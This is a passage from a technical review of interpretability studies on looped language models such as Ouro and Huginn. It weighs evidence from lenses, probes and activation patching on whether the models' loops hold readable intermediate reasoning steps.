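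Engineers already use draft predictions from early loops to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a fast model proposes several words and a slower one checks them together, keeping the proposals up to the first mismatch. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes how a looped model can do both jobs, with its early loops proposing words and the full number of loops checking them. This saves time only if the early drafts are usually right. *LoopSpec* (2026) reports that intermediate predictions can come very close to the final ones in a looped version of Llama 3.2, and *LoopAhead* (2026) also found frequent agreement. *LoopSkim* (Xiao and Li, 2026) uses later loop ends to correct drafts before the final check, which made generation faster on every model tested. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* reports larger speedups from drafting with one full loop than from drafting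 with the first layers of an ordinary transformer.

### How much an early word reveals

If the word settles in loop 1, the later loops may contain little reasoning to read, and this is probably true for most words in ordinary text. Jin and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B gave its top word a probability of at least 95 percent at 68 percent of GSM8K positions. Decoding "the" at the end of each of four loops does not show how the model solves a problem.

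But most of the difficulty can lie in the minority of words that change. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-2.6B scored 51.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with one loop, 67.6 with two, 73.6 with three and 74.6 with four. Choosing an option takes a single decision, so the 23-point gap can't come from small errors accumulating over a long text. The gap is larger on harder questions. Kirin tested another version of Ouro on a set of new reasoning questions, counting a question as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The model solved 38 percent with one loop and 84 percent with two.

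Small differences also add up over longer answers. If one loop picks the full model's token 94.9 percent of the time and the misses are independent, it will reproduce a 100-token solution about once in 200 attempts. Some of the differing tokens will be mistakes, though not all. Jin and colleagues compared two ways of running their fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B with two loops per token. One matched the full model's tokens 95.4 percent of the time and scored 74.9 percent on GSM8K, while the other matched 98.4 percent of the time and scored 85.3 percent.

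Averages over all words can hide the loops' contribution. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the top word changed only slightly more often on the hardest of five levels of maths problems than on the easiest, by less than 0.08 changes per token. They conclude that the loops don't contribute more on harder problems. That may be true, but most words in a solution to a hard problem are still easy, and this measure weights every word equally.

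Even when a word does change, the drafts show when the model revised its answer but not why.

### Why exit gates stop late

If most words settle in the first loop or two, Ouro's exit gate ought to stop early. But Olszowiec and colleagues found that the gate signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the word had settled. For LoopUS's own gate, the delay was 16.6 loops.

Much of Ouro's delay probably comes from how Olszowiec and colleagues defined a stop. They looked for the first loop from which λ, the probability of stopping at a loop once the model has reached it, stays above 0.5. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) explains that Ouro's own rule adds up the exit probabilities and stops when the total reaches a threshold. Wang and Reid recorded average exit probabilities of 3, 14, 34 and 49 percent for the four loops. The running total of these averages passes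 0.5 at loop 3, but they imply λ values of about 0.03, 0.14 and 0.41 for the first three loops, all below 0.5.

The gate's training makes values above 0.5 rare. In its second stage, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate towards a target probability of continuing,

w = σ( 50 × (I − 0.005) )

where I is the amount by which another loop lowers the prediction loss, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the correct word has already settled, and another loop raises its probability from 90 to 95 percent. The loss falls by 0.054 and w is 0.92, so the target strongly favours continuing. If another loop brings no improvement at all, w is still 0.44. The target for λ is 1 − w, which is never more than 0.56. A gate trained this way can pass a threshold of 0.5 only when it predicts almost no further improvement. Its late signal is consistent with early settling, because it tracks gains in confidence as well as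 changes of word.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) found that the released version of Ouro runs every loop for every token and then uses the gate to choose which loop's prediction to output, so the gate doesn't save computation. The gate can only choose this way because every loop ends in a usable prediction.

Simple rules often choose a depth about as well as Ouro's gate. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared the gate with rules such as stopping when the top word is probable enough or when the hidden state barely moves. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were small and came from single runs, so the result is closer to a tie than a defeat for the gate. Kirin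 found that when the gate chose one depth for each whole question, it did no better than randomly assigning the same mix of depths, apart from one narrow win on 50 questions. Zhu and colleagues had better results when the gate chose a depth for each token.

Popescu and colleagues also showed that the quality of early predictions depends on how training weights them. They trained small models to do nested arithmetic in at most six loops. With equal weight on every loop's loss, a model needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 95 percent accuracy. With more weight on early loops, it needed 2.5. Letting it stop when it was confident reduced the average to 1.4.

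Models whose weights came from a learned gate did worse. With the same emphasis on early loops, the best of them needed 2.8 loops to reach 95 percent, and none reached 98. To find out whether the gate or the hidden states caused this, the team froze both kinds of model and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on the states from the fixed-weight models but brought no improvement on those from the learned-gate models, so the problem was mainly in the states. A poor reading from an early loop may therefore reflect how little training that loop got, rather than an inherent limit of looping.

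### Whether later loops revise earlier answers

Zhu and colleagues looked for changes in a model's answer between loops on a task where such changes were plausible. They gave the model pairs of Quora questions and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing, which was ambiguous for many pairs. Across 1,000 pairs, the answer after loop 2 matched the answer after loop 3 only 55.1 percent of the time and the answer after loop 4 only 36.1 percent of the time.

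Zhu and colleagues also trained linear probes on Ouro-1.4B to predict each loop's answer from its hidden states. The probes did well on states from the same loop but poorly on the state at the end of the previous loop. A probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that reasons in text, predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model had written any reasoning. They conclude that Ouro's loops help determine the answer, whereas Qwen's written reasoning mostly justifies an answer the model has already reached.

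The probes and the agreement figures do show that later loops change the answer, but 36.1 percent agreement is oddly low for a yes-or-no question, since two coin flips would agree half the time. If the answer were "yes" for 80 percent of pairs at loop 2 and 20 percent at loop 4, and the two sets of answers were otherwise independent, they would agree on 32 percent of pairs. A general shift from one answer to the other could therefore produce most of the disagreement without any new computation about individual pairs. Such changes would still be readable at the loop ends, but they would be weak evidence of reasoning.

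These results concern a single difficult decision, so they don't contradict the finding, averaged over whole texts, that most words settle early. They do complicate Zhu and colleagues' proposal to use an early draft as a stand-in for the final output, because the draft is least dependable on close decisions like this one.

Luo and Yu ran a cleaner test of whether Huginn's later loops revise its answers. They recorded the scores of four answer options partway through the loops and how much the remaining loops changed each score. They then reassigned those changes among the options in all 24 possible orders, which keeps the sizes of the changes but removes their connection to particular answers. On MMLU, Huginn's real changes preserved the intermediate answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the reassigned changes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figures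 were 70 and 77 percent. Huginn's later loops therefore overturn answers a little more often than changes of the same size would by chance. In Ouro-1.4B, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Matching the final answer and being right

All of these measures compare a draft with the model's own final output. Luo and Yu also checked Huginn's answers to 128 MMLU questions against the correct ones. Between loop 4 and loop 32, 24 wrong answers became right, 7 right answers became wrong, and 30 changed from one wrong answer to another. The remaining 67 answers stayed the same, and only 20 of those (30 percent) were right.

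Huginn scored close to chance in this format. Its final accuracy was 34 percent on MMLU and 21 percent on ARC-Challenge, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing, so some of the switches between wrong answers may be little more than noise. A stronger model would presumably get a larger share of its unchanged answers right.

More loops can make some predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues checked every loop's prediction of the next word in the prompt, where the correct word is known. The base versions of Ouro did best at loop 3 or 4, close to the four loops they were trained with. The Thinking versions, which Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned on worked solutions, did best at loop 1 or 2 on most sets of prompts and then got worse. In the larger Thinking model, the loss was 22 percent higher at the last loop than at the first. Its prediction changed from right to wrong on 6.3 percent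 of prompt tokens and from wrong to right on only 3.9 percent.

Olszowiec and colleagues ran these models for six loops, two more than in training, which probably exaggerates the decline. The extra loops can't explain all of it, since the predictions started getting worse before loop 4. Yet the same larger model depends on its later loops to solve problems. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, it scored 3 percent with one loop and 70 percent with three. Fine-tuning may have adapted the later loops to writing solutions and made them worse at predicting other people's text. If so, the best loop to decode depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer.

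For 3 to 11 percent of prompt tokens, depending on the model, an earlier loop predicted the right word but the last loop didn't. A model that changes its prediction several times has several chances to hit the right word, so these cases don't show that the model knew the word and then lost it. Picking out the correct loop requires already knowing the word, and a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop.

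## The case that loops hold no readable chain of thought

Loops might hold the reasoning steps that lead to a prediction of the next word, as well as the prediction itself. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as reasoning implicitly in its hidden states. If it reasons in steps, the right lens might decode them in order. Lu and colleagues looked for such steps in July 2025 and found little evidence of them.

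### The rank-order test

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, from a set of 2,000 earlier used to test GPT-3. They told the model to return only the final answer and included four examples in the prompt that gave answers without working. Huginn ran for 16 loops, and they decoded the hidden state of the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

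Words can be ranked by their lens scores, with rank 1 the highest. If a model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, "6" should rise towards rank 1 in the early loops, and "7" should do so some loops later. If the two rise together, or "7" ranks above "6" throughout, the ranks give no evidence that the model works in steps.

### Two lenses on the same state

Lu and colleagues first tracked the rank of the model's eventual answer through every layer on 100 of the sums. They reasoned that a smooth climb, like the one nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2, would count strongly against a latent chain of thought, because separate steps should show up as jumps. The rank did jump, but in a pattern that repeated every four layers, the length of Huginn's core. Under the logit lens, the answer mostly ranked well in the first three core layers of each loop and dropped far down at the fourth. Under the coda lens,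 it ranked well at the fourth layer and poorly at the others.

Here are the top five words from each lens for one example at loop 16:

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

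The logit lens alone would suggest that the state at the fourth layer holds nothing about arithmetic, but the coda lens shows a list of candidate answers there. The coda lens probably does well because the coda normally receives that layer's output. The logit lens's failure is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer has to serve both the coda and the next loop, which may force it to store content differently from the other three.

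A swing that repeats every four layers is better evidence of how each layer stores content than of steps in an arithmetic calculation. It also fits Blayney and colleagues' finding that the layers of many looped models repeat the same stages of computation on every loop.

The logit lens's poor rankings at the fourth layer conflict with Wang and Reid's finding that the next word's probability peaks there under the same lens. The two teams used different text and different measures. Wang and Reid averaged probabilities over ordinary replies to chat prompts, and a few high probabilities can dominate such an average, whereas a few very bad ranks can dominate an average rank. That might account for the disagreement, but it leaves some doubt about which layers of Huginn the logit lens can decode.

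### How the two results moved

For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept only the 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate result and final answer were different single digits. They read the third core layer with the logit lens and the fourth with the coda lens, since those pairings gave sensible words, and used the word "the" as a baseline.

Both results climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Readings from the other core layers showed no sign of steps either. For most questions, however, the two results swapped places at around loop 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not investigate further. Both results were near the top by then, so a small change in their scores might have been enough to swap them.

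### Accuracy without written steps

Lu and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of reasoning in Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K. If the loops can replace written steps, a model that writes only the answer should do better with more loops.

Huginn's score rose slightly with more loops and then levelled off. It was 3.11 percent with 4 loops, 4.47 with 8, 4.93 with 32 and 4.62 with 256. On the standard test set of 1,319 problems, the scores for 8 and 256 loops work out to 59 and 61 correct answers. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, with 64 loops per token, it scored 24.87 percent under strict scoring, which requires a set answer format, and 38.13 percent under flexible scoring, which doesn't.

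*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reports a similar result for Huginn, which scored 5.5 percent on the first 200 problems with 32 loops. Under the same conditions, Ouro-1.4B scored 6.5, 20, 22.5 and 23 percent after loops one to four. But most of that gain came at the second loop, where Ouro also improves on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic. Merin notes that Ouro's first loop may just give poor outputs, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

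These scores are good evidence that Huginn's loops cannot replace a written solution. Writing out a solution gives the model many more passes through its layers and lets it read each intermediate result back as new input. Huginn's training may also explain part of the plateau. According to Wang and Reid, training sent corrections back through only about eight loops on average, so the model was not directly trained to spread a calculation over 50. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) instead train a looped model specifically for latent reasoning in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*.

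Low accuracy is much weaker evidence about readability, because a model could make mistakes in readable steps or reach the right answer through steps that no lens can read.

### Problems with the rank test

The word "the" is a poor baseline. Huginn's prompt for the 67 questions contained four examples, all with single-digit answers. A model that had learned only that a digit comes next would rank all ten digits higher, including the intermediate result and the final answer, while "the" stayed low. The decoded lists roughly fit this pattern. For the example in the table, the coda lens's top five at loop 8 were 5, 1, 6, 2 and 7, and at loop 16 they were the same digits in a different order. The intermediate result and the final answer could therefore have risen together mostly because of the answer format. A digit that appeared nowhere in the problem would have been a better baseline.

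The test also relies on "6" appearing as a candidate for the next word at a point where the next word should be "7". Training penalises a model for giving probability to the wrong word there. This favours storing a 6 that the calculation needs in a form that the unembedding doesn't turn into the word "6".

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, shows that a model can do multi-step work while failing this kind of test completely. The model, which has 30 million weights and a looped block of four layers, learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. Lam-Muir asked it 340 new questions that each required following a chain of one to ten facts. The correct answer reached the top rank on 334 of them, typically at the first loop for one-fact questions and rising to the fourth for ten-fact questions, so longer chains took more computation. Yet the entities in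 the middle of the chain never surfaced through the unembedding, at any loop or chain length.

Lam-Muir presents this result as agreeing with Lu and colleagues, and it does agree that the steps can't be read with this method. But it weakens any argument that the steps are absent because they can't be read. The method also matters, since Massoli and colleagues could decode intermediate entities from another small looped model trained on chains of facts.

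The main test could also miss the order of steps that happen within a single loop. Because each lens worked well at only some of the four core layers, Lu and colleagues followed one layer per loop. If Huginn multiplied in its first two layers and added in the next two, both results would appear in the same loop and seem to rise together. Lam-Muir's model apparently followed several facts per loop, since its ten-fact chains took about four loops.

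Lu and colleagues also read only the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed an intermediate result held at another token. Merin tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, by asking for the capital of the country a given city is in, which the model answers without writing the country's name. When Merin replaced the whole hidden state at the city's name with the state from a city in another country, the answer changed to that country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of cases. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country 92 to 100 percent of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there had no effect through layer 20.

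Even a value that is certainly present at the last token can be hard to read. Merin made ten copies of each of a set of word problems, identical except for one digit. By comparing the copies, a probe could recover the digit from Ouro-1.4B's state at the last token 92 to 97 percent of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, recovered it 15 to 23 percent of the time, where guessing would give 10 percent. This difficulty is a weaker objection to the results of Lu and colleagues, because they used bare sums, where ordinary probes read the numbers in the question almost perfectly. But their lenses had no training on the task, so a trained probe might still find what they missed.

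Finally, Huginn solves only 19 percent of the full set of problems, so on most of them there may be no successful chain to find. Restricting the test to the 67 correct answers helps, but some of those may have been guesses that involved no calculation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might exist in a subtler or more distributed form than their tools can detect. They ran no causal interventions and suggest them as the next step.

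### A student replication

von Busch (2026) decoded Huginn again in January 2026 for a course project, published as BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*. The project arrived at the coda lens independently and found that it gave readable words in the later core layers, while the plain logit lens did not. On a word problem about cakes sold in the morning and the afternoon, the decoded words included "adding".

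In the most interesting example, Huginn was given 732 + 359, ran 32 loops for each token and correctly wrote 1091. While it was producing the third digit, the top word at the end of each loop was "0" up to loop 22 and "9" from loop 23 on. If the model had stopped after 16 loops, it would have written the wrong digit. On a true-or-false logic puzzle, the probability similarly settled on the correct answer as the loops went on.

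von Busch interprets these shifts as signs that latent reasoning may be readable. They do show that Huginn can correct an answer late in the loop, but a change from a wrong answer to a right one is a revised prediction, which is different from an intermediate step. In this sum, the tens column is 3 + 5 = 8, plus 1 carried from the units, which makes 9. If the early loops had shown "8", that would have looked like a partial result awaiting its carry. "0" has no such role in the calculation.

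The project took about 30 hours, discusses only a few prompts in detail and includes no interventions, so it can't establish how common such corrections are. It does confirm that the coda lens gets sensible words from Huginn where the logit lens fails, and it gives a reason to run more than 16 loops on harder sums.

### Later probes and interventions

No published study appears to have repeated the rank-order test on Huginn with trained probes or interventions, though several have done part of this work.

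Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's loop states whether the model's answer would be correct. It reached an AUROC close to 1.0 on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. It improved as it received more loops, then levelled off. Kirin also notes that readability in Huginn rises with more loops. But the classifier reads the states for every output token and predicts only whether the answer is right. It could succeed partly by recognising easy problems, and its predictions don't show which intermediate results the model reached.

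Merin's study of Ouro-1.4B, the closest thing to a repeat, used short word problems of the form a + b − c, such as 30 stickers plus 30 more minus 13, and had the model write only the answer. A probe can appear to read a + b when the state merely holds separate copies of a and b, so Merin compared the probe with an identical one that received only the digits from the question. After loop 4, the probe for a + b beat this baseline by 21 percentage points, but only once the model had the first digit of its answer. The sum was not readable at the last token of the prompt, the position that Lu and colleagues had used.

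The reading also changed correctly with the problem, and when someone in the story took stickers away instead of giving them, the state matched a − b better than a + b. Still, the signal made up less than 1 percent of the variation that remained after Merin removed the copied digits and the answer. It is also ambiguous. Because a + b equals the answer plus c, a probe could read a + b from a state that held the answer and c, even if the model had found the answer some other way. Replacing the part of the state that encodes a + b changed the answer as predicted in about 4 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for a random part and 91 percent for the part that encodes the answer. Merin leaves open whether the model uses a + b at all.

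Wang and Reid intervened on Huginn using factual questions instead of sums. When they swapped the unstated link in a two-step question for another, the answer changed to match in only 5 of 90 cases. The method can affect Huginn's answers, since removing the concept a question was about left only 61 percent of previously correct answers intact, while removing an unrelated word left all of them intact. But Huginn answered just 28 percent of the two-step questions correctly before any intervention, so the failed swaps have the same weakness as the failed rank test. On one riddle about the old currency of the boot-shaped country, Huginn wrongly answered "euro", and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy at any layer.

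A different experiment by Wang and Reid is better evidence against a long chain. Huginn receives the prompt again on every loop, so they could change one word of it partway through. The final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when only about four of the 16 loops remained. On questions this simple, then, Huginn needs only about four loops to get from prompt to answer, and any steps it takes must fit within them.

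## The case that loops hold readable intermediate steps

The third view is that loops work through nameable steps, which a suitable probe or lens can decode in order. The best evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know every correct intermediate result in advance and can check each loop against it. In an early example from 2023, Yang and colleagues used a regression probe that improved with every loop, whereas in an ordinary 12-layer transformer it did best around the tenth layer.

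### Following links around a cycle

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle called directed permutation traversal. Each prompt lists 16 links, such as 3 → 11 and 6 → 2, in shuffled order. Together the links form a single cycle, and the prompt asks which number is reached after a given number of hops from a given start. For example, four hops from 3 might lead to 11, 6, 2 and finally 9. Training never scored the intermediate numbers for such a question, so a model could find the 9 in any way that worked.

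Instead of taking one hop at a time, a model could first work out where every pair of hops leads, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights, which would cover eight hops in three rounds. That model would not need to represent the third or fifth number on the route.

The main looped model, a carry loop, applied four layers eight times, for an unrolled depth of 32. The team compared it with an ordinary transformer that had 32 separate layers and about eight times as many weights. Under the same training settings, the looped model solved the puzzle in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. When the team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, the ordinary model solved it in four runs out of five. Looping therefore helps here but isn't necessary, so the two kinds of model can be compared on how they reach the same answers.

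To find the route, the team trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token before the answer, with a separate probe for each layer and each hop. They counted a number as readable when the probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a control with shuffled labels. On eight-hop questions, the results depended on how many loops the model had. All three designs in the table have an unrolled depth of 32.

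| Layers × loops | Loops compared with hops | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | more loops | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finishing by loop 12. The third run reached the answer by loop 10, but hops 2 to 7 were never readable. |
| 4 × 8 | the same | Roughly one hop per loop in all three runs. The first hop took about two loops, and a later loop made two hops. |
| 8 × 4 | fewer loops | Several hops within single loops in both runs. |

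The number of reasoning steps in a loop can therefore vary. Training fitted the walk into the loops available, so reading the 8 × 4 model only at the ends of its loops would miss some of the steps. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a readable route, since the third run of the 2 × 16 model answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly without one. It may have found a shortcut, such as combining pairs of hops.

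In the ordinary transformer, by contrast, the probes found only the starting number in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions, in the run shown in detail. All three intermediate numbers and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30. Adding a prediction loss at three intermediate layers made the numbers become readable more gradually, though in uneven steps, in the two runs that solved the puzzle.

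Another test shows that a looped model can follow the links forward one by one even when a shorter route exists. On a cycle of 16, 12 hops forward lead to the same place as four hops back. In one run of the 2 × 16 model, the probes read all 12 numbers on the forward route, with peak selectivities of 0.92 to 0.96. Selectivity for the numbers on the backward route peaked at no more than 0.29.

### Whether the model uses the route

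The team then tested the states with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They took two prompts with the same cycle but different starting numbers and copied states from one, the donor, into the other after a chosen loop. They copied only the states at the last token before the answer and at the answer's first digit. If those states drive the rest of the calculation, the model should finish the donor's walk.

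It did on six-hop questions. In two of the three runs the team followed most closely, every answer matched the donor's when the copy came after the second loop or later. In the third run, this took until the sixth loop.

This is good evidence that the copied states determine which walk the model completes. It is weaker evidence that they mark the current number, since a state that identified only the starting number could pass the same test. Sesodia and colleagues also tried copying states from a donor with a different cycle. If a state encodes only that the walk is at 6, the model should continue from 6 along the links in its own prompt. The resulting number appeared more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19 percent of answers in that run. The states may therefore carry information about the donor's cycle beyond its current position.

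The model's own output layers revealed the intermediate steps less reliably than the probes did. In one run of the 4 × 8 model, applying the output layers after a given loop gave the number for that hop, with a probability that rose from 53 percent at hop 4 to 100 percent at hop 7. But this worked in only one run of each design. In the others, the output layers gave only the final answer, although probes could usually read the steps. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Lu and colleagues, who used lenses and trained no probes, found so little in Huginn.

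### Following facts stored in the weights

In the cycle puzzle, the prompt contains every link. Massoli and colleagues studied the harder case in which the model must recall each link from its weights. They used small looped models that Kohli and colleagues released, trained on an invented world of 200 entities, ten kinds of relation and about 2,000 facts.

A prompt with names in place of the abstract symbols might be "Ann, boss, neighbour, doctor". If Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's neighbour is Cho, and Cho's doctor is Dee, the model should answer "Dee". The bridge entities, Ben and Cho, are in neither the prompt nor the answer, and training scored only the answer.

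The main model ran a block of four layers six times. Linear probes could read its bridge entities in chain order, each at the token for the relation that led to it, so Ben would appear at "boss" and Cho at "neighbour". On chains of ten facts, the probes could typically read with confidence as far as the first entity by the start of loop 2, the third by loop 3, the fifth or sixth by loop 4 and the eighth by loop 5. The model therefore followed two or three facts per loop.

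The team tested whether these entities mattered by changing them partway through the calculation:

1. They took a base question and found the furthest entity that the probes could read. In the example, this might be Ben, at the token "boss".
2. They chose a donor question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. Suppose it has reached Eli instead of Ben.
3. From the probe's weights, they worked out which directions in the hidden state distinguish one entity from another. These spanned 199 of its 768 dimensions.
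4. They replaced only that part of the base state with the donor's, and let the model finish.

As a formula, the new state is

h′ = h + P( h(donor) − h )

where P keeps only the entity directions. If the model uses this part of the state as the current entity, it should go on to look up Eli's neighbour and then that neighbour's doctor.

The change moved along the chain much as predicted. One loop after changes at loops 2 to 4, the next two entities on the donor's chain were the probes' top choice in 81 to 98 percent of cases and the third was in 31 to 71 percent, while the fourth was essentially unaffected. By the end, changes at loops 2 to 5 had produced the donor's answer in 79 to 97 percent of cases. Equally large changes to a random part of the state with the same number of dimensions did so in only 10 to 21 percent.

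It seems unlikely that the patch worked by inserting the final answer directly. After patches at loops 1 to 4, the model almost never predicted the donor's answer before loop 5, and then did so in 77 to 98 percent of cases.

The experiments also included a control in which swapping states should not change the answer. Suppose Fay's sister is Ben. A question that starts "Fay, sister" reaches Ben by another route, and if its remaining relations are also "neighbour" and "doctor", its state should be interchangeable with the original. The answer stayed the same in 99.57 to 99.87 percent of cases, and in more than 98 percent even when the swap replaced the whole state at that token. This addresses the doubt that the cycle experiments left open, because the two questions start from different places and share only the current entity and the remaining relations.

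These are probably the most convincing interventions on a looped model's intermediate steps, but all of them used a single set of trained weights. The team could patch only questions whose chains were readable up to the typical point for that loop. Those made up 51 to 97 percent of test questions, depending on the loop, across loops 2 to 5.

The model's own output layers would have revealed almost none of this. At the answer position, they gave the starting entity or a bridge entity before the second-to-last one in at most 6.7 percent of chains, in any loop or version of the model. The unembedding did not reveal the steps in Lam-Muir's small model either, but here a probe could read them and the model used them. However, the unembedding does sometimes show a change of step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a recurrently trained model on two-fact questions.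 At the token for the second relation, that relation's probability began to fall at layer 6, while the answer's began to rise.

### Chains longer than any in training

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two small looped designs on chains of up to 11 relations, then looked for intermediate steps on longer chains using logit-lens readings and interventions. They used longer chains because a model might memorise a separate procedure for each length it has practised.

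The first design is a re-read loop that runs once for every token in the prompt and keeps its current entity at a marker token at the end. After each loop, the logit lens at that marker gave the correct next entity in the chain, at every step of 32 chains of 14 relations each. The lens probably works well because the model gives its answers at the same marker, and the loop stopped earlier when the model trained on shorter chains. An intermediate state in a long chain therefore resembles a final state in a short one.

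In the intervention, the team swapped the marker's state between two questions. Suppose the first question has reached Ben and the next relation in the second is "doctor". After the swap, the model should produce Ben's doctor for the second question, which it would not normally have produced at that point for either question. This happened in every test at step 5 and in 95 percent of tests at step 14, three steps beyond the longest training chain. This is strong evidence that the model had separate, reusable representations of the current entity and the next relation.

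The second design, a carry loop, was trained with a random number of loops. Its entities appeared at successive relation tokens, as in the model Massoli and colleagues studied. On chains of 14 relations, replacing the state at the fifth relation with one from a different chain changed the final answer as predicted in 73 percent of 64 questions. At the twelfth relation, beyond the training range, a replacement changed the next entity as predicted in 56 percent of cases. The two designs also differ in other ways, including normalisation and where they give their answers, so the gap can't be attributed to re-reading alone.

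This carry loop also produced content that was readable but no longer usable. The team copied an entity's state soon after the model had worked out the entity, and again after further loops. The logit lens still identified the entity correctly from the later copy 96.9 percent of the time. But when the team inserted that copy further along the chain, the score for the correct next entity was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the earlier copy. Adding a single direction, the same for different entities, to the later copy restored the score to 0.698. A name decoded from a loop may therefore be a leftover that the model can no longer use in later steps.

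Liang and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, where a model gave correct answers without readable steps. One of their tasks starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the prompt, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, the re-read model handled chains longer than those in training, but most of its early intermediate results were only weakly readable.

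Their explanation is that some tasks don't require every step in full. With a modulus of 50 and a next multiplier of 10, the current values 3 and 8 both lead to 31:

3 × 10 + 1 = 31

8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which leaves 31

A model could treat 3 and 8 as the same value without losing accuracy. When the modulus is prime and the multiplier isn't a multiple of it, multiplication never maps two different values to the same result. The re-read model's steps were much more complete on tasks that kept every value distinct, such as the chains of entities and the same arithmetic with a modulus of 11. A full chain of steps seems to appear most reliably when the task requires one, and a lot of ordinary language doesn't require one.

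### Reading Ouro and Huginn

In the best-known example from a pretrained looped model, Ouro is given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Wang and Reid read the middle layers of each loop using a Jacobian lens aimed at the end of that loop. In loop 1, the lens gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", which relate to the literal object. In loop 2, it gave "Italy", which was still readable in loops 3 and 4. The model may have kept "Italy" in those later loops or worked it out again.

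The order makes sense because the literal meaning comes before the unstated country that links the boot to the currency. "Italy" therefore looks much more like an intermediate step than an early prediction of the next word.

Wang and Reid's other examples are weaker. The "eighty" at the end of loop 2 for 47 + 38 may just be the start of the answer, which didn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4. A partial result such as 15 or 70 would have been better evidence that the model adds in steps.

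Huginn was also given the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" was the lens's top word by loops 2 and 3, and it was still readable near the end with lenses aimed at later loops. But Tokyo is the answer, and the intermediate step would be Japan. With a prompt about the currency of the country that is home to the Eiffel Tower, "French" was readable by loop 3, which is closer to an intermediate step.

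A second version of the boot riddle asked what currency the country had used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". Wang and Reid counted how often certain words were among the main components of the model's states. "Euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. The model seems to have gradually discarded the obvious association in favour of the right country. However, the counts cover the reply as well as the prompt, so some of the "Italy" readings may come from places where Ouro was writing "Italian" or had just written it. Counting only the prompt would be a fairer test of unwritten reasoning.

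Interventions give some support to the evidence from the riddle. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid took a concept the answer depended on and replaced its lens direction with that of another concept throughout loops 2 to 4. Ouro's answer changed to match in 38 percent of trials, close to the 42 percent for the much larger ordinary model Qwen3.6-27B. The rate varied greatly by subject, from 33 of 48 trials for countries to 24 for animals, 16 for months and zero for numbers. This is fairly good evidence that Ouro uses what the lens reads for concepts like Italy, but the method provides no such evidence for sums like 47 + 38.

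The two-step questions that Huginn mostly failed are closer to the riddle. Swapping the unstated link changed Ouro's answer as predicted in 26 of 90 cases, although the model had answered only 43 of the 90 correctly before the swap.

### Whether the small models are representative

One objection is that the small models' tasks and training were unusually favorable to working in steps. Each task repeats one simple operation, which suits a block of layers that also repeats. Training also included chains of many lengths, so the number three hops along the cycle is an intermediate step in one question and the correct answer to another. Ordinary text rarely provides this kind of training, and Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that the same step-by-step route would form without it.

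The language examples do come from general models, but there are only a few of them, and Wang and Reid acknowledge that they picked the words to track by hand. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary at hundreds of places in the network, so a researcher can easily find a word that fits what they expected.

Merin's warning that a probe may only be detecting copies of the input applies here too. Comparing near-identical prompts recovered a digit from Ouro-1.4B, but the same method also recovered a colour word from an irrelevant sentence 99 to 100 percent of the time.

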